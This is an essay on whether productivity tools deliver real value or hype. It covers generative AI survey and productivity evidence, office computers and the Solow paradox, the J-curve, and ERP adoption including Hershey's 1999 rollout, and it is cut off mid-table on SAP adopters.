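# Productivity Tools and AI: Real Value, Hype and the Record of Earlier Software Booms

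## What productivity, real value and hype mean

A productivity tool is a product that people buy to get more done in the same time. Examples include spreadsheets, paper planners, the software that keeps a company's orders and accounts and, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, many artificial intelligence products. Each had a boom that lasted a few years, when sellers promised a great deal and customers rushed to buy. Evidence of whether the tools helped came later, if at all.

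Strong sales don't show that a productivity tool saves time. Somebody who pays a monthly fee presumably expects the tool to be worth at least that much, but may value it for something other than output, and the expectation may be wrong. A company's purchase is even weaker evidence, because the person who signs the contract is often not the person who uses the software.

Generative AI is software trained on a very large body of examples to produce text, images or computer code on request. A chatbot answers one message at a time, while an AI agent carries out a task of many steps with little supervision, such as finding a fault in a program, rewriting the code and running the tests. Some vendors charge by the seat, meaning one paid licence per user, whether or not that user ever opens the program. Others charge by the token, a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes. A token bill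 shows that someone used the software, but not whether the use produced anything.

### Output per hour, and what it leaves out

Labour productivity is output per hour worked, or per worker, for a firm, an industry or a country. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *What’s the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?*, explains it with imaginary trench-diggers. Alice employs ten people who dig a mile of trench a day by hand. Bob employs two people who dig the same length with an excavator, so his labour productivity is five times hers. But the excavator costs as much as eight more employees. Once it is counted as an input, the two companies have the same total factor productivity, which compares output with labour, capital and whatever other inputs statisticians can count. Carlos, with two people and the same kind of excavator, digs a mile and a half a day. His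 total factor productivity is 50% higher, and the reason could be better scheduling, better training or something nobody has identified.

For changes over time, the Bureau's handbook page *Office of Productivity and Technology* gives a formula, which in words is roughly:

growth in total factor productivity = growth in output − (capital's share × growth in capital) − (labour's share × growth in labour)

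Total factor productivity growth is the part of output growth that neither more labour nor more capital explains. The Bureau counts software as capital, so a tool whose benefits only just cover its price can raise output per hour without changing total factor productivity, as in Bob's case. Better management and economies of scale can also raise total factor productivity, so a rise doesn't prove that a particular technology worked.

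The Bureau's main productivity measure leaves out some useful work. It covers about three quarters of the US economy, excluding government, households and the non-profits that serve households, because statisticians estimate the output of those sectors mostly from what the workers earn. If a state school teacher halves the time she spends on marking, the measure does not change. It also does not change if an office worker saves twenty minutes and takes a longer coffee break, because paid breaks count as hours worked and output stays the same.

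### Worth buying, with no extra output

The teacher may still be glad to have the tool. Comfort is a real benefit, and so is a better lesson plan, even if it took as long to write as the old one. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed Danish workers in late 2024. In workplaces that encouraged chatbots, users more often reported better quality and higher job satisfaction as well as saved time. They also suggest that workers may value using a chatbot as an amenity of the job, like a pleasant office. An employer who pays for this amenity may keep staff more easily and see no change in output per hour.

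Economists measure such benefits in money as consumer surplus, the difference between the most a person would pay for something and its price. Gross domestic product does not include it. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an estimate by Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson that American users of generative AI gained roughly $97 billion in consumer surplus in 2024, when four large vendors took in about $7 billion in US revenue from the technology. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers, 2026) reports online experiments in which US adults chose between keeping AI chatbots for a month and giving them up for a sum of money. On average, they valued a month's access at $98 in July 2025 and $124.50 in March 2026. Across 115 million adult users, the March figure comes to $172 billion a year.

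The median, though, was $11.40, meaning half the sample would have accepted that much or less to go without. A minority of keen users accounts for most of the total. People also tend to ask more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it, so the totals are probably too high. By July 2026 the value per person had fallen slightly, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's tracker for the same project. Even so, the estimates make it hard to argue that users get no value, whatever the productivity figures show.

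Companies also buy AI tools because their rivals do. Suppose two firms bid for the same contracts and one starts to produce more polished bids with AI. The other has to follow or lose work. Each firm's decision is sensible, but both now pay for the tool while the number of contracts and the industry's output stay the same. In a survey of chief executives published by IBM (2025), 64% said the risk of falling behind leads them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understand the value. The executives surveyed also said that only 25% of their AI initiatives had delivered the expected return over the previous few years. IBM sells AI services and so has an interest in the subject, but the 25% figure is unfavorable to companies that sell AI.

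### Hype, and why it can sit beside value

Here, hype means expectations or spending that run ahead of the effects shown at the time, whether or not those effects arrive later. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) adopts a stricter definition from the philosopher Placani, "the misrepresentation and overinflation of AI capabilities and performance", under which hype is always a kind of untruth. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) is closer to the looser sense, describing over-promising about the future that sometimes leads to breakthroughs and often does not.

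The looser definition has a practical advantage, since anyone can apply it with a dated promise and a dated measurement, without deciding whether the seller was honest. Its drawback is that every investment runs ahead of its results to some degree, so a sound early bet can count as hype for a while. It therefore helps to look at how far ahead the expectations run. *AI and Productivity* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, examines about 490,000 transcripts of US companies' earnings calls from 2000 to 2025. It reports that about 95% of the sentences linking AI to productivity concerned future gains, compared with about three quarters of the sentences that discussed productivity without AI.

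AI can be valuable even if investors are overexcited about it. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told reporters in August 2025 that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI, and also that AI was the most important thing to happen in a very long time. His company sells AI, so he had a reason to promote it. Nolan (2025), in *Wall Street isn’t worried about an AI bubble. Sam Altman is*, also cites a warning from the investor Ray Dalio that people confuse the success of a technology with the success of investments in it.

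Railways are the standard precedent. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, argues that British investors in the 1840s had reliable figures showing that demand would fall short, and invested heavily anyway. The mania ended in one of the great financial crashes. Elsewhere Odlyzko puts the spending, scaled to today's US economy, at $4 to $5 trillion, and adds that it is easy to argue that Britain as a whole came out ahead, because it got the railways. This does not hold for every bubble, however. Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, cites Odlyzko's view that the next railway bubble, in the 1860s, was a disaster for investors, and that its social gains may not have outweighed their losses. Benefits may also come late. Economists describe a productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity first falls while firms train people and reorganise work,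 then rises.

### How a gain shrinks between the task and the economy

A claim that AI "raises productivity by 40%" could refer to a task, a job, a firm or the whole economy. A task is one defined piece of work, such as drafting a letter, and a task-level gain is the time saved or quality added on it in a trial. A job is everything one worker does in a week. According to *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026), research so far suggests that task-level gains do not carry over one for one into labour market outcomes, and simple arithmetic shows why.

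In a hypothetical example, one task takes 8 hours of a 40-hour week, and a tool cuts that time by 40%. An effect of that size is realistic. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a 2023 trial of professional writing, people with generative AI finished about 40% faster.

| Step | Time saved per week | Share of the week |
|---|---|---|
| The task takes 40% less time | 3.2 hours | 8% |
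| The worker uses the tool on a quarter of occasions | 48 minutes | 2% |
| Half of that saving goes on checking the result | 24 minutes | 1% |

Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* points out that a spreadsheet could carry a bad input through a calculation but did not make up the arithmetic, whereas generative AI can make plausible errors. Someone therefore has to read what the AI writes, and this checking deserves more attention than it usually gets.

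The 1% saving is not yet a gain for the firm. Twenty-four minutes a week is about five minutes a day, which can easily be lost. The firm gains only if the worker uses the time to produce something it can sell, or if it pays for fewer hours. If the drafts go to a manager who reads at the same pace as before, they will wait longer on her desk. The gain for the economy is even smaller, because many workers do not use the tool and some firms grow only at their rivals' expense.

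Real data follow the same pattern. In a US survey from November 2024, workers who used generative AI reported saving 5.4% of their hours in the previous week. *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) combined such answers with data on hours and wages and estimated a 1.1% productivity gain for the whole workforce. The figures have since grown. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that by the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the past week. Workers used it for 6.3% of all work hours and saved 2.2%. On these self-reported numbers, people save roughly one hour for every three they spend with AI, but the economy-wide figure stays low because they spend so few of their hours with it.

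To predict future gains, forecasters use the same formula, multiplying the share of tasks that AI can do by the gain per task and labour's share of costs. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses 19.9%, 175.1% and 57%, which gives a gain of about 20% over ten years. This result depends heavily on the 175.1% figure, which is a projection for future models. If a 175% boost means 2.75 times as much work per hour, the time saved is 64%, and using 64% in the formula lowers the result to about 7%. The economist Daron Acemoglu, whose forecast Humlum and Vestergaard cite, expects AI to add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth, or under 1% over the decade. Because these forecasts differ so much, AI's effect on productivity has to be measured.

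### What each kind of study can show

In a randomised trial, chance decides which people or tasks get the tool, so researchers can credit a difference in results to the tool. This is the best evidence on the work the trial covered, but it is a poor guide to other work. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found gains of about 20–60% in laboratory trials of generative AI and 15–30% in real workplaces. More than 70% of the experiments they reviewed used simple, well-defined tasks.

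An event study tracks people before and after they adopt a tool and compares them with similar people who had not adopted it. It can follow ordinary work for months. But if the most enthusiastic workers adopted the tool first and were improving anyway, the study overstates the tool's effect.

Surveys reach many people quickly and are almost the only way to learn about comfort or job satisfaction. For speed, they show only a reported gain, which is the improvement that users or managers say they got. People can be wrong even about whether a tool sped them up or slowed them down, as happened in a trial of AI coding tools. Companies rarely check whether reported gains are real because, according to Davenport in *Ten Reasons Why We Won’t See Productivity Improvements from GenAI*, they do not run controlled experiments.

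Humlum and Vestergaard linked survey answers from 25,000 workers in 11 occupations to Danish registers of pay and hours, which do not rely on workers' memory. Two years after the launch of ChatGPT, they could rule out average effects larger than 2% on either pay or hours, and they found no effect even among daily users who reported substantial gains. But the registers do not record output, so they cannot show whether someone did more work in the same hours for the same pay, and 85% of the chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks.

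National statistics cover nearly the whole market economy, including effects that no single firm would notice. But they make it hard to identify causes, and a technology may not show up in them for years, as Robert Solow remarked of computers in 1987. They are also revised later. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* describes a revision that removed about 403,000 jobs from US employment growth while output was growing strongly. The revision raised measured output per worker, but the increase might reflect people working with AI or merely company spending on AI infrastructure.

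Findings about AI also become outdated as the tools change. The Danish workers had access to the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, and a null result for those chatbots does not establish what effect an agent has in 2026. Each AI result therefore needs the date of its data and the generation of the tool.

The same questions apply to all eight cases, three from earlier booms and five from generative AI. What did the sellers promise? What did people buy, and did the users or someone else choose it? What did anyone measure, at which level and with what kind of study? Where the measured results fell short of the promise, did the gap later close, did it remain, or did people stop measuring it?

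## Office computers and spreadsheets, 1975 to 2000

Between 1975 and 2000 most American offices replaced typewriters, adding machines and paper ledgers with computers. In 1975 a company's computer was usually a mainframe, a large shared machine that specialists ran in a separate room for payroll, accounts and similar calculations. Offices that produced many near-identical contracts, legal briefs or insurance forms could also buy dedicated word processors, which did little except store and edit text. IBM launched its PC in 1981, and by the mid-1980s personal computers, which could run many kinds of programs, were replacing dedicated word processors.

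### Promises and spending

Sellers promoted office computers mostly as a way to save on labour. According to Attewell (1994), in *Information Technology and the Productivity Paradox*, they assured buyers that fewer people could do the same work, or that cheaper semi-skilled staff could replace expensive skilled staff. Researchers could later check both claims because they were about labour productivity.

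In 1990 US businesses spent about $61 billion on hardware, $18 billion on purchased software and $75 billion on data processing and computer services, or $154 billion in all. Hardware was about 40% of the total. Attewell points out that total industrial investment had been roughly flat for two decades while the share going to information technology kept rising. This implies that firms paid for computers partly by putting off other purchases, including staff training. Training later turned out to be one of the things that made computers pay off.

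Computer use spread quickly. The New York Review of Books cites a sample in which about 40% of businesses invested in computers in 1977 and more than 80% did by the late 1990s. Executives made most of the large purchases. Stephen Roach, an economist at Morgan Stanley, accused them of "rolling the dice" by spending large sums while tolerating internal accounts from which they could not tell whether the money had paid off.

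### One budget, recalculated

Many early buyers of spreadsheet programs bought them for their own use. Dan Bricklin and Bob Frankston released VisiCalc for the Apple II in 1979, and some managers bought the computer mainly to run it. Lotus 1-2-3, which came out for the IBM PC in 1983, added charts and a simple database. In both programs the user fills a grid of cells with numbers, or with formulas that refer to other cells. When one number changes, the program recalculates everything that depends on it.

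Suppose a manager has drawn up next year's monthly budget on paper, and the finance director raises the assumed pay increase from 5% to 6%. The manager must recalculate and rewrite 52 figures: twelve each for wages, payroll tax, total costs and profit, plus four annual totals. A mistake in January will carry through to the end of the year. With VisiCalc, the manager changes the 5 to a 6 and the program recalculates the other figures.

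Spreadsheets made revising a budget so much faster that no trial is needed to establish the gain. Their effect on the manager's working week is less obvious. If a revision takes two hours on paper, the department might do two, for a total of four hours. If a revision takes ten minutes on screen, the finance director may well ask for twenty-four, which also take four hours. The extra revisions may or may not improve the final budget, but the department works the same number of hours.

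The clerks who did the arithmetic were more exposed. NPR's *Planet Money* reported in 2015 that the United States had lost about 400,000 jobs for bookkeepers and accounting clerks since 1980 and gained about 600,000 for accountants. Spreadsheets may have contributed to both changes by making calculation cheaper and increasing companies' demand for analysis. Over those 35 years, payroll software also improved, tax rules changed and the economy grew, so the spreadsheet's share of either change is unknown. The decline in clerical work also began before 1980. Paul Osterman, whose study Attewell reviews, found that between 1972 and 1978 a 10% larger stock of computers in an industry was associated with 1.8% fewer clerical workers, after allowing for changes in output and wages.

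The results of word processing trials depended on who was typing. Jeremy Leonard, writing in World Economic Affairs (1999), describes controlled experiments from the early 1980s that compared composing a document on a word processor with the older method, in which a professional wrote a longhand draft and a secretary typed it. The word processor was not appreciably cheaper, because highly paid people spent longer composing and made more revisions without much improvement in quality. But the gains were very large when professional typists in typing pools switched from typewriters. Searches of computerised databases took between a seventh and two thirds as long as searches through reference books. However, these studies mostly ignored the cost of building the database, and libraries kept paying for the books as well.

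The gains on individual tasks were real, and some were large, but they went to specialists who spent all day on one task. The boom of the 1980s gave general-purpose computers to people whose work was more varied.

### Solow's remark and the evidence behind it

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow reviewed *Manufacturing Matters*, by Stephen Cohen and John Zysman, for the New York Times Book Review. Cohen and Zysman believed that programmable automation had revolutionized manufacturing and that American industry had failed to exploit it. They said they did not need to show a break in productivity growth, because that would depend on how effectively firms used the technology. Solow's review, *We'd Better Watch Out*, calls this a cop-out. He wrote that everyone felt a technological revolution had taken place, yet productivity growth had slowed everywhere, even in Japan. He followed this with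 the famous line, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics."

Solow made the remark in passing, in a review of a book about factories, and offered no data on offices. Economists nevertheless named a puzzle after it, and Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson have since written of the puzzle's return. Behind it was a slowdown in productivity growth. *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1998) puts US labour productivity growth at 2.9% a year from 1948 to 1973 and 1.1% afterwards. Total factor productivity growth fell from 1.9% to 0.2%.

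The productivity slowdown began around 1973, before managers had spreadsheet software, so office computers cannot have started it. Zvi Griliches, a leading specialist in productivity measurement, thought it was a separate problem that had more to do with science and inventiveness. I think it helps to separate two questions: why productivity growth slowed, and why the firms and industries that spent most on computers had so little to show for it.

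Roach found that white-collar productivity in services grew by only 0.7% a year between 1982 and 1987, although these industries accounted for most of the country's spending on information technology. Such technology made up 38% of insurers' capital stock and 26% of banks', yet productivity in finance and insurance had been falling since 1973. Gary Loveman studied about 60 business units of large manufacturers between 1978 and 1984 and found no measurable contribution from information technology to output. Ernst Berndt and Catherine Morrison studied 20 manufacturing industries from 1976 to 1986 and found that more information technology was associated with more labour and lower output per worker.

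While some studies found no benefit from computers, Timothy Bresnahan calculated that mainframes had been worth at least 1.5 to 2 times their cost to financial firms and their customers between 1958 and 1982. He inferred this value from what the firms were willing to pay. Attewell objects that this method assumes that firms could not buy a lot of computers and get no benefit, which was the point in dispute.

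In a 1993 literature review, Erik Brynjolfsson grouped the possible explanations for the lack of measured productivity gains from computers into four categories: measurement error, time lags, gains that firms took from one another, and mismanagement. Triplett later listed seven explanations, which overlap with Brynjolfsson's and add the possibility that computers were too small a part of the economy to matter.

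### Too small to see, or badly measured

The argument from size multiplies an input's share of income by its growth rate. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, cites estimates by Daniel Sichel for 1987 to 1993. Computer hardware grew by about 17% a year and earned about 0.9% of national output, while software grew by about 15% and earned about 0.7%:

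(0.9% × 17) + (0.7% × 15) ≈ 0.26 percentage points of growth a year

Computers were such a small share of the capital stock that even very fast growth in them added little to output growth. When Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel assumed that computers earned unusually high returns, their estimate of hardware's contribution to annual growth rose only from about 0.2 percentage points to 0.3 or 0.4.

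Computers were a small share of the nation's capital, which explains much of why their effect did not show in the national figures. This explanation does not apply to insurers, because computers were a large share of their capital. The standard calculation also cannot test whether computers were a worthwhile investment, because it assumes that they earned a normal return.

A related suggestion was that statisticians exaggerated the growth of computing. Government price indexes treat a faster machine as more computer for the money, but a faster machine does not help a person type letters any faster. Triplett rejects this suggestion, arguing that customers paid for the extra capacity, so it should count as investment whether or not anyone used it well.

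Mismeasured output is a more plausible explanation. Griliches observed that more than 70% of private computer investment went into trade, finance, property and other services, where output is hardest to measure. Cash machines, for example, let people withdraw money at midnight, but that convenience does not appear in the measured output of banks. Even here the gain is uncertain, because research that Triplett cites found that a cash machine handled a transaction for about half the cost of a teller, but customers then made about twice as many, smaller withdrawals, so the bank saved little or nothing.

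The larger difficulty is that mismeasurement can explain the slowdown only if measurement got worse when growth fell, and by enough. David calculates that the economy's shift towards industries that are hard to measure accounts for less than 12% of the fall in labour productivity growth. The errors would also have built up gradually, whereas growth fell abruptly. Kevin Stiroh found weak results among heavy computer users even in industries such as stone, clay and glass, whose output is not known to be especially hard to measure. Triplett guesses that mismeasurement has the right sign to resolve the paradox but is too small, and this seems right. It could hide some of the benefit of computers without explaining the slowdown.

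Triplett and David disagree about whether the rate of new product introductions rose. Many business economists thought the large number of new goods proved the productivity statistics wrong. Triplett replies that productivity growth depends on the rate of new product introductions, not the number. The average American grocery store stocked 2,200 products in 1948, 9,000 in 1972 and 19,000 in 1994, so the range roughly quadrupled in the earlier period and only doubled in the later one. David answers that these figures ignore turnover, since shops also drop old products. On his rough estimate, new products rose from about 9% of the stock in 1975 to 46% in 1992. Neither count measures how much consumers benefited from the new products.

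### Rivalry, waste and poor software

Some uses of computers help one firm at another's expense, so they could produce high returns for individual firms and nothing for the economy. Bresnahan, Paul Milgrom and Jonathan Paul concluded that better information in the stock market mostly affected who received the gains, and did not add to the total. But this kind of rivalry does not fit the early evidence very well, because it implies that heavy users should have beaten light users in the same industry. Loveman found no such payoff, and neither did a pilot study of 40 large firms that Paul Strassmann reported in 1985.

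Other critics blamed the buyers. Triplett quotes a 1998 *Wall Street Journal* report that companies abandoned 42% of their information technology projects before completion. Morrison, in work that Leonard summarises in World Economic Affairs, estimated the benefit of each extra dollar invested in computers in 20 manufacturing industries. The benefit exceeded the cost from 1972 to 1976, roughly equalled it from 1977 to 1981, and fell below it from 1982 to 1987, as the PC arrived. Manufacturers therefore seem to have bought too few computers before the boom and too many during it.

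The psychologist Thomas Landauer put more of the blame on the tools. In *The Trouble with Computers* (1995), he argued that office software was too hard to use and did too little that was useful, largely because its makers seldom tested it on ordinary users doing ordinary work. David gives a possible historical reason. The PC displaced machines designed for one job because it was more flexible, and software companies then competed by adding features, which took time to learn and used up the speed of each new processor. Including support, training and time lost to tinkering, a PC could cost a business ten times its purchase price, so cheaper hardware hardly reduced the total cost.

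An obvious objection is that customers kept buying. Triplett finds it troubling to explain so much spending by a market failure. Triplett adds that companies should have invested more and learned to use the machines if people had used good ones badly, but had already invested too much if the machines were less useful than buyers had expected. The evidence on abandoned projects and word processing shows that waste was common, but not that it was large enough to cancel the gains elsewhere.

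### The dynamo and the factory

The economic historian Paul David thought it was too soon to judge computers' effect on productivity. From 1989 he compared the computer with the electric dynamo, which took about four decades to raise productivity in American factories.

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the factory power system that the dynamo replaced. In a typical nineteenth-century factory, one steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of every floor, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were running. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, and a breakdown could stop a whole room.

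The first factories to electrify kept all of this and changed only the engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. Group drive came next, with each motor turning a short shaft for one cluster of machines. This typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%. But fuel was only 0.5 to 3% of production costs, so the saving was less than 1% of the total.

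The large gains came with unit drive, which gave every machine its own motor. Manufacturers could now arrange machines in the order of the work. With the shafts gone, cranes could travel overhead, buildings could be lighter, and a fault stopped only one machine. The US Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into the same floor area. In 1901 Professor F. B. Crocker told fellow engineers that manufacturers often reported 20 or 30% more output from the same space, machinery and workforce. He was relaying manufacturers' reports, and he had co-founded a company that made electric motors. But national output per hour in manufacturing did later grow faster, by 3.1% a year after 1919 compared with 1.3% before.

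Electric motors supplied about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and did not pass half until the 1920s. David estimates that computers provided 0.56% of the services of business equipment in 1979 and 13.8% in 1990. On that measure, computerization when Solow was writing was at a stage comparable to electrification in about 1900. Like the factories that put an electric motor in the basement, many companies added PCs to their mainframes and used them as display terminals, without changing how anyone worked.

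Triplett doubts the comparison with electricity because the price of computing power had fallen more than two-thousandfold in about 45 years, far faster than the price of electricity ever did. Old water mills survived for decades because water power was still cheap, while mechanical calculators vanished almost at once. Computers therefore took over the most valuable calculations early, and each later use was worth less than the one before. If so, there may be no large delayed gain to come.

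David replies that the price of a processor differs from the price of getting work done. On Sichel's estimates, the price of computer services, including software, fell by 7.9% a year from 1987 to 1993, close to the 7% a year for electricity between 1899 and 1948. But David's main point is that the pace of change depends on reorganisation, whatever the price. Triplett's argument is strong for calculation but weaker for uses that require a company to change its procedures, since the company must still reorganise its purchasing department, for example, however cheap chips become.

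David presented the comparison as a reason not to be disappointed with the results by 1990, not as proof that a surge would come. Anyone can defend a failing technology by asking for more time, so the argument needed evidence that reorganisation explained why some firms gained and others did not.

### The J-curve

A tool needs spending on training, reorganisation and new procedures before it pays off. Economists call this spending complementary investment. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) models how it affects productivity statistics. Statisticians count a computer that a company buys as an asset. Staff who spend months working out how to use the computer also create something of lasting value, but statisticians record only their wages and the lost output.

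A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who produce 100 units a year. It buys new software, and ten of the workers spend a year redesigning the firm's processes around it.

| Year | Workers producing | Measured output | Redesign work, valued at cost | Output including the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| During | 90 | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| After | 100 | 115 | 0 | 115 |

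Measured output per worker falls by 10% and then rises by 28%. If the redesign is counted as output, output per worker stays level and then rises by 15%. The official figures therefore understate growth at first and overstate it later. Even the 15% overstates the gain in total factor productivity, because the new processes are an extra asset that contributes to output. If they last five years, the 10 units invested in them lose 2 units of value a year, and a 10% return on the investment is 1 unit. About 3 of the 15 extra units are therefore the yield on that investment, and the remaining 12 are the gain in total factor productivity.

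The example also shows a weakness in the J-curve argument. If the redesign fails, output goes back to 100, but the year of the redesign looks exactly the same, with 90 units and ten people in meetings. A dip in productivity is therefore consistent with both the J-curve and waste, and only results from later years can distinguish them.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues use share prices to estimate the hidden assets. If a company's market value rises by more than its visible investment, they treat the difference as intangible capital. This is ingenious, since investors have a motive to value things that accountants leave out. But when overexcited investors bid share prices too high, the estimate includes some of the excess as capital.

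After the adjustment, total factor productivity is 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and, in the published version (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021), 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. The widening gap implies that the official figures were still understating growth, by roughly 0.3 percentage points a year. On this account, the economy as a whole had not yet reached the later phase, in which official figures overstate growth.

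### How the paradox eased

Studies of the 1970s and early 1980s had mostly found that computer investment had no effect on productivity or a negative one. Better evidence came first from firms. Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt studied about 600 large US companies between 1987 and 1994 and found that computer investment produced productivity gains two to eight times greater than other investment did, as Leonard reports in World Economic Affairs.

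Returns that high are suspicious, since companies should have kept buying computers until the advantage disappeared. David offers two explanations. Computers lost about 20% of their value a year, so they had to earn more than a building or a lathe to break even. Companies with many computers had also spent heavily on skilled staff, training and reorganisation, and most of the excess return went away once researchers allowed for that spending. The gain came from computers combined with these other investments.

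Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt tested this directly in 2002 with data on several hundred large US firms. They found that computers, new ways of organising work and new products each benefited a firm more if it also had the other two. The new ways of organising work gave teams and individual workers more say over how to do their jobs. The finding supports David's account, but it comes from comparing firms, and well-run firms may simply be better at everything, including buying computers and training people.

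Dale Jorgenson, Mun Ho and Kevin Stiroh later estimated that US labour productivity growth rose from about 1.5% a year between 1973 and 1995 to 2.7% a year between 1995 and 2000. They attributed well over half of the growth in the later period to information technology, both because businesses invested heavily in it and because computer and chip makers became much more efficient.

The second part is weak evidence about offices, because a factory that makes better chips for less money raises national productivity however its customers use them. The McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consulting firm, reported in 2001 that six industries accounted for nearly all of the net acceleration in productivity growth: retail, wholesale, securities trading, telecommunications, semiconductors and computer manufacturing. It attributed much of the acceleration in retail to Wal-Mart, whose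 managers had found better ways to run large stores and warehouses, often with computers, and whose competitors had to copy them. Hotels and retail banks also spent heavily on information technology in those years but saw no such acceleration.

Robert Gordon of Northwestern University was the best-known sceptic. In 2000 he argued that the productivity revival came from the manufacture of computers and other durable goods, together with an economic boom of the kind that always lifts productivity for a while. After allowing for the boom, he found no acceleration in productivity in the other 88% of the private economy, where most computer users worked. He also thought that the computer's most valuable uses were already old, and that it could not compare with electricity or the internal combustion engine.

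Later data partly contradicted him. Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh estimated growth at about 2.5% a year from 2000 to 2006, a period that included the dot-com crash and a recession, so the boom cannot have been the whole explanation. But growth slowed again from about the middle of that decade. The acceleration that economists credit to office computers and their networks lasted about ten years, while electrification had changed the trend in manufacturing for a generation.

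## Company-wide business software and the dot-com crash

In the 1990s, large companies began to replace their departments' separate programs with enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which keeps orders, stock, production plans, accounts and staff records in one shared database. When a salesperson enters an order for 500 cases of chocolate, the system can reserve the stock, check the customer's credit, schedule a truck and prepare the invoice. With separate programs, staff in several departments often retyped the same order, and the sales office and the warehouse could have different figures for the same stock.

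A shared database only works if everyone records things the same way and at the right moment, so a warehouse that used to ship first and do the paperwork later has to stop. A company can instead rewrite the software to suit its habits, but later upgrades may wipe out the changes. The head of SAP's American business told CFO magazine in 1999 that customers should modify the code only as a last resort. Allied Waste, a rubbish collection company, scrapped a $150 million system it had inherited in a takeover because it did not think the system would suit the way the company worked.

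Most of the money went on what the previous section called complementary investment. A typical project cost about $15 million and took 21 months, according to *Investment in Enterprise Resource Planning* (Hitt, Wu and Zhou, 2002). Consultants accounted for 60% of the cost, software licences for 16%, hardware for 14%, and training and the company's own staff for the remaining 10%.

### Why so many firms bought it

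SAP, a German company, launched its enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, R/3, in 1992 and came to dominate the market among large firms. By 1998 ERP vendors were taking in $17.2 billion a year in licence and maintenance fees, and more than 60% of multinational companies had installed such a system. The vendors promised faster order processing, smaller inventories and up-to-date figures for managers.

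The approach of the year 2000 gave companies another reason to buy new software. Many old programs stored the year as two digits, so they would read 2000 as 1900 and might miscalculate or stop. Companies faced a fixed deadline and could either pay programmers to repair the old software or put the money towards a replacement. Hershey, the Pennsylvania chocolate maker, spent $6 to $8 million on testing and repairing the systems it meant to keep, and replaced the others. For such buyers, part of the benefit was avoiding a breakdown in January 2000, which was worth paying for but did not raise output per hour above its previous level.

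Buyers also got little disinterested advice. CFO pointed out that neither the vendors nor the consultants who installed the systems had much reason to discourage a customer. In a 1996 presentation, SAP executives said their users included six of the ten largest American companies, seven of the ten most profitable, and nine of the ten with the highest market value. A chief executive could not tell from this list whether the product had made those companies profitable or whether they could afford it because they already were.

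### Hershey's Halloween

Hershey's project combined R/3 with customer software from Siebel and logistics software from Manugistics. Purchasing, the ledger and factory stock went live in January 1999. Orders, billing, shipping and finished stock were due in April but started three months late, on 5 July, just before retailers began ordering for Halloween. Orders then went out late or incomplete while sweets piled up in the warehouses, and Wal-Mart and Kmart bought extra from Mars and Nestlé. CNNfn's *Hershey outlook turns sour* (1999) reported that the company warned on 13 September that its annual earnings would be 8 to 10% below analysts' expectations.

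Hershey Foods' *Form 10-Q* (1999) for the third quarter gives the figures people usually quote. Sales fell 12% from a year earlier and profit fell 19%. But Hershey had sold its pasta business at the end of January. Pasta brought in about $29 million that month, judging from the company's sales for the year with and without it. At that rate, the loss of pasta would explain nearly $90 million of the quarter's $150 million decline in sales. The remaining $60 million or so is between 5 and 6% of Hershey's other sales.

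The trouble also had causes other than the software. Hershey Foods' *Proxy Statement* of March 2000 describes a distribution network that was already under strain in 1998, partly because an acquisition two years earlier had added 30% more products. Excluding pasta and a small Russian business, 1999 sales fell by 2.8%, or $114 million. Baseline, a technology magazine, put the lost sales at about $150 million, which presumably includes growth that Hershey had expected but did not get.

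Hershey Foods' *Proxy Statement and 2000 Annual Report to Stockholders* (2001) reports that the company's US retail sales lagged the industry's growth in the first half of 2000. Sales for the full year were 6% higher than in 1999, according to Just Food. Hershey did learn to run the software, as it later upgraded its SAP system on schedule and below budget. It is harder to say whether the system ever repaid its cost of roughly $115 million, because a new distribution centre was also due to open in 2000 and some of the growth came from the return of lost orders.

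CFO contrasts Hershey with the oil company Amoco, which brought R/3 into its 17 business groups in five stages over about three years, without installing other new software at the same time. Amoco had problems, but no disruption on the scale of Hershey's.

### What adopters gained on average

Reporters cover failures like Hershey's and vendors publicise their successes, so neither kind of story shows how the typical buyer fared. Hitt and his co-authors obtained SAP America's record of every R/3 licence it sold between 1986 and 1998. They matched the buyers to published company accounts and compared about 350 adopters with other listed American firms in the same industry and year.

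Companies that adopted the software were between 2.3% and 4.2% more productive, after allowing for the labour and capital they used. Among the largest companies, where computer spending could be taken into account, the gap was 1.7% to 2.7%. Investors also valued adopters about 13% more highly relative to their assets, though this premium was under 3% among the largest companies.

Good companies may simply have been more likely to buy R/3. The researchers therefore also compared adopters with themselves before, during and after installation.

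| Measure | Change once installation began | Further change on completion | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity (value added) | +3.6% | −4.7% | −1.1% |
| Productivity (output) | +2.4% | −1.7% | +0.7% |
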